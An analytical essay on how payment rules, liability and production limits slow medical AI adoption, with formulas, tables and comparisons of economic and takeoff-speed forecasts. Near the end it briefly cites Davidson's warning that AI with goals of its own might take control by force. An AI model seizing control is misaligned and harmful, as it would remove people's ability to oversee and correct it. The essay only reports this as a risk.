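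Economists who study diffusion between countries estimate separately how late a technology arrives and how intensively a country then uses it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) does this with data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues did the same for 31 technologies and found that developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Intensity matters for medical AI because the formula depends on the share of scans that AI reads, which hospital surveys don't measure. Fink and colleagues also point out that the logistic curve fits the number of adopters better than it fits total use, so the smooth curves in the example are a simplification.

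### Why cheaper care may not shrink the bill

The formula measures the labour and equipment that AI frees for other uses. It doesn't predict a fall in health spending, because spending depends on prices and on how much care people receive.

Suppose reading a scan costs a clinic $100 and AI cuts that to $75. If the insurer still pays the same fee, the clinic keeps the $25 and the country's health bill doesn't change. If the insurer cuts its fee by a quarter, the bill falls only if the number of scans rises by less than a third. With 40% more scans:

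$75 × 1.4 = $105

Spending rises by 5% even though each scan is cheaper. Whether the country is better off depends on what the extra scans find. AJMC's account of a 2026 panel on health-care value warns of "care cascades", in which one test leads to others, and of upcoding, in which clinics bill for a more expensive service than they provided. Both would raise spending without improving anyone's health.

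Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, expect AI to raise total health spending in the short to medium term, even as it substantially improves access and quality. They blame fee-for-service payment and the few large hospital groups and insurers that dominate many markets. They call their analysis a thought exercise, so it carries less weight than a measurement, but it is consistent with evidence that users of AI scribes billed more and with the prediction from the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop.

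Forecasters who look for AI's benefits in the health budget could therefore miss them, as could those who look in GDP, which doesn't directly count extra years of life. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. If so, the 9.45% of a year's GDP in the example understates the loss from the delay.

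### When one sector lags behind

The formula treats health care as a part of the economy that AI can improve or leave alone without affecting the rest. That works for small changes, but the effect of large ones depends on how easily people can substitute one good or service for another. Cheap software doesn't help much with a broken hip, and a patient with a perfect diagnosis still needs a bed and a nurse.

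The economist William Baumol explained why costs rise in sectors whose productivity grows slowly. As other industries become more productive and raise wages, hospitals have to pay nurses more to keep them, although each nurse cares for about as many patients as before. Care becomes more expensive relative to everything else, and if people still want it, it takes up more of the economy. AEI's *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025) notes health care's long history of below-average productivity gains, and Paragon reports that its share of GDP has nearly tripled since 1970. Ageing and new treatments account for part of that rise. But if AI spreads quickly elsewhere and slowly in medicine, 18% of GDP is probably too low for later years of a forecast.

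Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper. In their model, sectors that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when AI automates much of the economy, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks "weak links" and show how much they matter. Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of costs. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

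(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their forecasts. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% even with σ at 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Doing the same to half of all paid labour, their stand-in for cognitive work, covers a third of GDP and yields:

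1.5^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19

That is a gain of 19%, which Jones and Tonetti print as 18%. (Conversable Economist attributes the 19% to replacing half of the economy's inputs, but it corresponds to a third.)

The same formula gives a rough idea of health care's importance as a weak link. With σ at 0.3, making health care infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 9%. Making everything except health care infinitely productive would only about double GDP, because people would still want care and there would be no more of it than today. The second figure is too pessimistic because workers would move into health care from the automated industries. Both figures assume that health care and other goods are as hard to substitute as the tasks within a business.

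### What the main forecasts assume about adoption

Daron Acemoglu of MIT produced one of the lowest estimates in 2024 and published it in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). His method is the formula above, applied to the whole economy. He took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that businesses could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. With an average cost saving of 14.4%:

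0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) therefore rises by about 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" assumes that 23% of the tasks exposed to AI will be profitable to automate within ten years. That figure depends on whether AI would be cheaper than a worker, so it doesn't account for cases where AI is cheaper but nobody can bill for it. The medical evidence would lower the figure for autonomous diagnosis and raise it for writing notes, but neither change would much affect the paper's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over the decade. If health care contributes in proportion to its size, it accounts for 0.12 percentage points of that gain, so even with no AI in medicine for ten years, the estimate would fall only to 0.54%.

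Other economists' estimates differ from Acemoglu's by far more than that. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels, including research and development. A forecaster who accepts that criticism will give more weight to whether AI can speed up research and less to hospital billing.

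Sahni and colleagues studied only health care. They estimated a saving of 5–10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars, from specific uses of the technology available in 2023. They thought this was attainable within five years without harming quality or access. In terms of the logistic example, they assumed nearly full adoption by year 5. If adoption followed the curve with its midpoint in year 12, the saving in year 5 would be $3 billion to $5 billion.

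That curve is too slow for some of the savings Sahni and colleagues counted. They estimate that administration accounts for nearly 25% of American health spending, and a hospital can automate scheduling or claims without FDA clearance or a billing code. AI scribes have already spread without either. The medical evidence therefore supports an early adoption midpoint for office work and a later one for diagnosis and treatment. Sahni and colleagues left out drug discovery, so the years a new drug spends in trials don't affect their estimate. A bigger problem is that they express the benefit as lower spending. If Kocher and colleagues are right about fee-for-service, AI could save all of that labour and national health spending could still rise.

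*GATE* (2025), a model from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in chips and algorithms increases the share of tasks that AI can automate, how automation raises output, and how some of that output pays for more AI. Its results depend on the settings users choose, and it can produce accelerating growth.

The GATE model includes delays from the extra cost of expanding computing power or other equipment too quickly, from energy shortages, and from tasks that users set to be hard to replace. None of these represents the delay facing a program that works and runs on existing computers but has no billing code. A user could imitate this delay by raising the cost of expanding equipment, but that would also slow the construction of data centres, which medical payment rules don't affect. To fit the medical evidence, GATE would need another step between when AI can do a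 task and when a clinic may use it and get paid. It would also need separate sectors, because it treats all work as one range of tasks that AI takes over in order.

One of the newest models, by Jones and Tonetti (March 2026), starts from an estimate that 87% of American productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if businesses had stopped moving tasks from people to machines that year. On this account, better machines contribute little to growth unless businesses use them for more tasks. The estimate depends on a list of which tasks businesses automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti compiled by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

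They then simulate two scenarios. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across private business, 3.6% a year, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5% a year, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Critics think even the faster scenario is too slow. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13% growth in 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, because of earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

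In this model, a business replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same. Medicine doesn't work like that, but the model suggests a way to turn a cost barrier into a delay. Suppose payment and liability rules make a $100 machine reading cost a clinic $150 in practice. The machine then has to become 1.5 times as productive, relative to a person, before the clinic switches. At the slower rate of improvement this takes:

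ln(1.5) / 0.036 ≈ 11 years

At the faster rate it takes about four. Rising wages would shorten both. Rapid progress can therefore overcome a barrier that only adds cost, but not a law that forbids AI from doing the task. Jones and Tonetti simulate something similar by assuming that people must always do 3% of tasks. In their slower scenario, that assumption makes no visible difference for 75 years, and then growth falls towards 0.5%.

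### What past technologies say about the length of the delay

Past technologies offer some guide to how long adoption delays might be. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention (45 in the 2010 published version), and the median was 35 years. The average lag was 57 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, eight for the internet and five for MRI scanners. The lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

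The newer study by Fink and colleagues puts the overall average at 41 years and adds more medical examples. Kidney transplants took 14 years, heart surgery 13 and liver transplants 19, compared with six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. Medical AI resembles both groups, because a company can distribute it as easily as a website, but using it to treat patients requires trained staff, approvals and somebody to pay.

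None of these numbers is suitable as the midpoint in the logistic example. They estimate how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and medical AI has already arrived in the United States. It still has to spread among American clinics, and averages across countries are little guide to how long that will take. The MRI figure also comes from only 12 countries, all of them rich.

Evidence from medical AI is more relevant. Of the 66 English hospital trusts funded to buy chest X-ray software, 24 had it working after 16 months and 43 after 23 months. A logistic curve through those two points has its midpoint at about 19 months and a growth rate of 2 a year, more than three times the rate in the example. A logistic curve can be fitted to any two rising points, so the fit doesn't show that adoption followed one, and a trust counted as soon as it used the software at all. Still, the figures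 suggest that installation takes a year or two once the money is available, so a midpoint in year 12 would need some other cause.

Forecasters also disagree about whether history is a useful guide to how quickly AI will be adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one camp that points to ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months and expects advanced systems to overcome their own deployment problems. The other camp argues that regulatory approval, liability and reorganisation will slow adoption however capable AI becomes, and that counting sign-ups is misleading. Medicine gives both camps some support, since chatbots have spread much faster than autonomous eye screening.

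### Separate parameters for payment, liability and production

The International Monetary Fund's 2026 scenarios already depend partly on how fast AI diffuses and how ready institutions are, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026). Giving payment, liability and production their own parameters is better than the simplest method, which is to cut the estimated gain by a general percentage, because the three obstacles affect different parts of the calculation.

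Payment mostly delays the start of adoption. Scribes didn't have to wait for a billing code, IDx-DR waited almost three years for one, and Medicare introduced codes for products like Pear's first app more than seven years after that app was authorised. A range of zero to about seven years covers all three.

**Liability** mostly reduces the saving. If, per scan, a program saves $25 and its developer must set aside $5 for injury claims, the saving falls by 20%. For assistive software, which existing malpractice policies usually cover, the reduction may be close to zero. The upper end for autonomous software is a guess, because few such products exist.

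**Production** limits the growth rate for manufactured treatments, but not for software, because a factory can make only so many doses a year. The range here is from 0.3 to the full growth rate of 0.6, with the same adoption in year 0. The lower figure is also a guess.

Modeling a rule that requires a clinician's review takes a fourth parameter, the ceiling. The table starts from the case with a midpoint in year 5 and moves one parameter at a time to the slow end of its range.

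| Parameter | Range | Gain in year 10, slow end | Gain in year 25, slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | 1.29% | 1.35% |
| Payment | 0 to 7 years' delay | 0.31% | 1.35% |
| Liability | 0 to 20% of the saving lost | 1.03% | 1.08% |
| Production | Growth rate of 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.68% | 1.34% |
| Review rule | Ceiling of 100% to 50% | 0.64% | 0.68% |
| All four together | – | 0.06% | 0.50% |

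A general discount of 50% would give 0.64% in year 10 and 0.68% in year 25, the same as the review rule. A forecaster who applies this discount is assuming a permanent ceiling, perhaps unintentionally. If the real obstacle is payment, the discount makes the forecast twice as high as it should be in year 10 and half as high as it should be in year 25.

The time needed for trials and installation belongs in the starting midpoint. Including it in the payment delay would treat justified caution as a friction that a new law could remove. The parameters also depend on one another. If the fee for an autonomous reading doesn't cover the expected injury claims, the liability cost becomes a ceiling on adoption. A company can also build a factory while it waits for a payment decision, so adding those two delays together could overstate the total.

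## What medical delays imply for takeoff speed

People use "takeoff speed" to describe both how fast AI adds to GDP and how soon it surpasses human experts. In the example above, a seven-year payment delay cut medical AI's contribution to GDP in year 10 by about three-quarters, but the same delay would hardly change the date at which AI surpasses human experts.

### Three meanings of speed

Suppose a company trains a model that reads head scans better than any radiologist and writes better code than the company's own engineers. AI capability rises as soon as training finishes, even if no one uses the model. AI research becomes more automated over the next few weeks, as the engineers hand over their work. The wider economy changes only when hospitals and other businesses use the model, which could take years for head scans.

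Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separated how quickly AI becomes capable from how quickly it affects the economy in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He measured the first by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His best guess was three years, with a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years. He expected actual use to take longer. He thought that if AI does what people intend, it would go from doing 20% of the economy's tasks to more than 95% in about ten years.

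The word "readily" makes this measure harder to apply to medicine than it looks. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines it to mean that organisations would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a task that AI does perfectly but no insurer pays for. It would also exclude chest X-ray software in most of the English trusts, which needed more than a year to install it. Davidson meant engineering and workflow rather than payment law, but anyone checking his forecast against hospitals will have to decide which tasks count.

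### Why hospital rules barely touch AI research

An AI company doesn't need a billing code, a licensed reviewer or a hospital's approval to have its model run experiments. In a footnote, Davidson gives the lack of such barriers as one reason to expect AI research to be automated before the rest of the economy. He guessed that by the time AI could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would be doing 20–40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

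Faster research can then speed up further research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that, for this to sustain itself with a fixed number of chips, doubling the research effort must at least double the quality of the algorithms. The company can then run twice as many digital researchers, who double the quality again. Estimates from past research leave open whether the returns are that high, and Medicare does not affect them.

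Medical delays can still affect AI research indirectly, most obviously through revenue. Davidson's model multiplies three things to get the effective computing power of the largest training run: the quality of the algorithms, the computing power each dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Suppose health care would have supplied 18% of AI companies' income, in line with its share of GDP, and payment rules block all of it. If the companies cut their spending on training in proportion, the run shrinks by 18%, or in powers of ten:

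log₁₀(1/0.82) ≈ 0.086

In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so the companies fall behind by 0.086/0.5 = 0.17 years, or two months. The real delay could be longer, because the lost income would also have paid for researchers and experiments. But it is extreme to assume that all of this income is blocked, since hospitals already pay for AI scribes and office assistants. AI companies also have large customers outside medicine. By early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

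Investors are harder to predict. They pay for chips years before the income arrives, so if many lost confidence in AI's commercial prospects, spending could fall by far more than 18%. A disappointing medical market might contribute to that loss of confidence, but most of the damage would probably fall on medical start-ups, as it did with Pear.

Revenue can also mislead forecasters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used it as one way of estimating when AI will take over coding, though the three preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. If payment rules held down income while the models kept improving, the revenue method would give too late a date.

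A shortage of data matters more for medicine than for AI research. Software that few clinics use produces few records of patient outcomes, so its developers learn slowly from its mistakes. This shouldn't delay an AI that writes code, but it could delay one that is supposed to beat the best human experts at virtually everything, because some medical skills may require data that only clinics can supply.

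The history of medical devices would be much better evidence about the pace of AI capability if AI companies faced something like the FDA. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a similar system, though he takes aviation as his example. He wants the government to require outside testing of the largest models, including tests for automated AI research, and to be able to block dangerous ones (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). But blocking a model's release wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using it in its own laboratory.

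### Four views of the next decade

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use it. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores, they found that most still relied on decades-old techniques.

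Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis model as one of their main medical examples of why AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection, so it looked accurate in testing but failed on the wards. This is a good argument for caution, but it is not evidence of slow adoption, since hundreds of American hospitals were using the model. Mammography software also spread quickly without helping patients. The evidence from medicine supports a narrower claim, that AI spreads slowly where a payer, a regulator or a licensing law stands in the way, and can spread quickly elsewhere even if it is unsafe.

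In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei concludes that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. The limits he expects them to face include the speed of experiments, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and habits, and physics. He is very sceptical that they could deliver a century of progress in one year.

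Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics partly support this, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter. The lung trial described earlier would then need 300 patients instead of 1,200. With 50 recruits a month and a year of follow-up, it would take 18 months instead of 36. But the follow-up would still take a year, and the earlier trials would add more time. This is a problem for his later suggestion in an interview that trials might take one year. The science writer Ruxandra Teslo objected to that suggestion in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

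The evidence from medicine is weakest for the claim in Amodei's essay that new treatments are generally used once they exist. The claim fits the GLP-1 drugs, which sold faster than factories could fill the pens, but not CAR-T, which reaches fewer than one in five eligible Americans, or Casgevy, which has reached about one in 300 eligible patients. By 2026 Amodei was more worried about institutions. He said treatments usually take seven to eight years to get from entering the regulatory pipeline to approval, and warned that, without reform, AI would "jam or overload" the system.

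Davidson's position lies between these two. He expects capability to improve quickly and the economy to follow several years later, because businesses reorganise slowly, threatened workers resist, and people hesitate to hand over important decisions. All three are familiar in hospitals. But he also says the lag could end abruptly if AI companies keep their best models for research while that research is still speeding up, then release far more capable ones all at once.

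The shortest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

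Lifland and colleagues extrapolate trends such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, and most of the resulting dates fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. None of their methods depends on how many clinics use AI, so evidence about clinics can't refute them. Better reasons for doubt are that METR's own range for the pace of progress was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The group's record is also mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%.

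### How much of the economy resembles medicine

Medicine combines three obstacles: the work requires a licence, somebody other than the patient usually pays, and products need safety approval before sale. The table roughly estimates how much of the American economy shares them. The GDP shares are rounded from national statistics, and the yes-or-no entries are judgements.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Licensed work | Third party pays | Safety approval |
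|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance and insurance | 7% | Some | No | No, but heavy supervision |
| Education | 6% | Most school teachers | Mostly government | No |
| Construction | 4% | Many trades | No | Permits and inspections |
| Transport | 3% | Drivers and pilots | No | Vehicles and aircraft |
| Utilities | 2% | Some | No | Yes |
| Legal services | 1% | Yes | Seldom | No |

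About 41% of the economy faces at least one of the three obstacles, but only health care, at 18%, clearly faces all of them. The 41% figure overstates the share of work they protect from automation, since a bank's programmers don't need a licence and a hospital can already automate its billing office. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, just over a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence, which suggests the protected share is closer to 20% than 40%. The 41% estimate also mixes spending with output and counts health insurance twice, so it is accurate only to within several percentage points.

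The rest of the economy won't necessarily adopt AI immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Models have improved greatly since then and those figures are surely out of date, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it. The English trusts lost much of their time to procurement, incompatible systems and duplicate forms, problems that manufacturers and retailers have too. Medicine's organisational delays are therefore a better guide to other industries than its billing codes.

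### What gave way in 2020

If AI's benefits become large enough, governments might simply remove the obstacles. The pandemic showed how fast they can do it.

Before March 2020, Medicare generally paid for video appointments only if the patient lived in a rural area and took the call from a clinic. On March 6, Congress authorised the government to waive those limits, and CMS announced the change 11 days later. Medicare patients had about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department. Hardly anything had to be built for this, because doctors and patients already had cameras.

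The payment rule had clearly been an obstacle, but the pandemic had also made in-person appointments dangerous. Later events help separate the two effects. The share of traditional Medicare patients using telehealth fell from nearly half in the second quarter of 2020 to about one in eight in the last quarter of 2023, although Medicare was still paying for it. Most states let their emergency waivers for out-of-state doctors lapse. Congress made home video appointments permanent for mental health care but kept renewing most of the other rules for short periods, and those rules lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025.

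Vaccines moved even faster by the standards of their field. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Within a few months, the American government had removed the obstacles of payment, manufacturing and liability by ordering doses before the trial results were in, helping several companies expand production and shielding the makers from most lawsuits.

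Pfizer's Covid vaccine trial took less than four months because the virus was spreading widely, a condition few other trials share. It enrolled about 43,000 people and had its final result once 170 of them had fallen ill, 162 of whom had received the placebo. At a tenth of the infection rate, it would have taken roughly ten times as long. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. But no regulator could find out that soon whether a treatment works against a disease that scars the lungs over years.

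The Covid vaccines faced a backlash despite their success. Just over a fifth of American adults took the updated version in the 2023–24 season. In August 2025 the FDA ended the emergency authorisations and limited approval to older people and those at higher risk. That month the health department also cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop vaccines with the same mRNA technology.

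Outside an emergency, a highly beneficial treatment can take much longer to reach patients. Pills that cure more than nine in ten people with hepatitis C reached American pharmacies in 2013 and 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2023 that only about a third of people diagnosed with the virus over the previous decade had cleared it. One of the first pills cost $84,000 a course, and many state Medicaid programmes restricted the drugs to patients who already had serious liver damage or had stopped drinking.

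The hepatitis pills helped patients at least as much as video appointments did. But hepatitis patients were often poor and fell ill slowly, while in 2020 everybody was at risk, including legislators. The government also already had emergency powers or could create them in days. AI that cures a common cancer might produce the urgency of 2020, but AI that reads scans 10% more accurately probably won't.

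### Could more capable AI change the institutions?

Davidson suggests that superhuman AI might get past regulators by convincing them, in good faith, to let it cure diseases. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) says she was unconvinced by a similar idea from an AI company employee. Her counterexample is housing, where she sees political will as the obstacle. Builders have known for decades how to make housing better, but it has become more expensive.

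AI can help with paperwork. It could draft a billing code application in an afternoon, or fill in every English trust's safety forms overnight. But the CPT panel still meets three times a year, and clinicians have to wait months to use a new code. Insurers can also use AI to look for reasons to refuse a claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even a very persuasive AI might win over the FDA long before it won over a medical board, because a regulator gives up little by approving a good product, whereas a radiologist who supports autonomous reading may lose income.

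Governments that want the benefits seem more likely to reform. Amodei proposes that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity, or computer-generated comparison groups in place of some trial patients. Companies could then use these methods as soon as they work. Reform has already begun in the United States, where in 2026 alone the FDA relaxed its rules for decision-support software, Medicare started paying for outcomes through ACCESS, and Utah let an AI renew prescriptions. All three changes are narrow, and Utah's drew opposition from the state's medical licensing board. Resistance will probably grow as AI starts to replace work that clinicians bill for, and cures may be less popular if they arrive alongside mass redundancies.

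All this assumes that people decide where AI is used, because billing rules would not restrain an AI that took control by force. Davidson warns that AI with goals of its own might do so, in which case its impact would grow faster than its capability had.

### How far to move each forecast

Medical delays should push back a forecast of AI capability by a couple of months at most, because of lost revenue, though a forecast of when AI will master every profession should have a somewhat longer tail because of the missing clinical data. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher shouldn't change at all. An objection that 2027 is too early would need to dispute METR's estimate or the extrapolations instead.

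Forecasts of economic change should shift later by years, but how many years depends on the milestone. Suppose one part of the economy adopts AI seven years after the rest, which is the slow end of the range for payment delays, and both parts follow the adoption curve from the GDP example.

| Share of the economy seven years behind | Delay in reaching 50% of all tasks | Delay in reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|
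| 18% (health care) | 0.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 41% (every sector in the table above) | 2.4 years | 5.4 years |

Delays across most of medicine would stop the economy from reaching 95%, but it could reach the halfway point almost without medicine. Davidson's ten years already include resistance and caution, so adding another four would count the same obstacles twice. The medical evidence is a reason not to shorten his ten years to match his three-year forecast for capability. It is weaker support for the view that change everywhere will take decades, because scribes and chatbots spread within a few years where nobody had to approve or reimburse them.

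Amodei's forecast needs the largest correction, but only in the part about when treatments reach patients. AI might well make a century's worth of biological discoveries in ten years, but if drugs still take up to eight years to get through trials and approval, the last of them would reach patients in year 18. If every drug moved as fast as the COVID vaccines, the last would arrive in year 11. Most of that seven-year difference depends on how large the drugs' effects are and how long the diseases take to develop, and only part on rules that a government could change.
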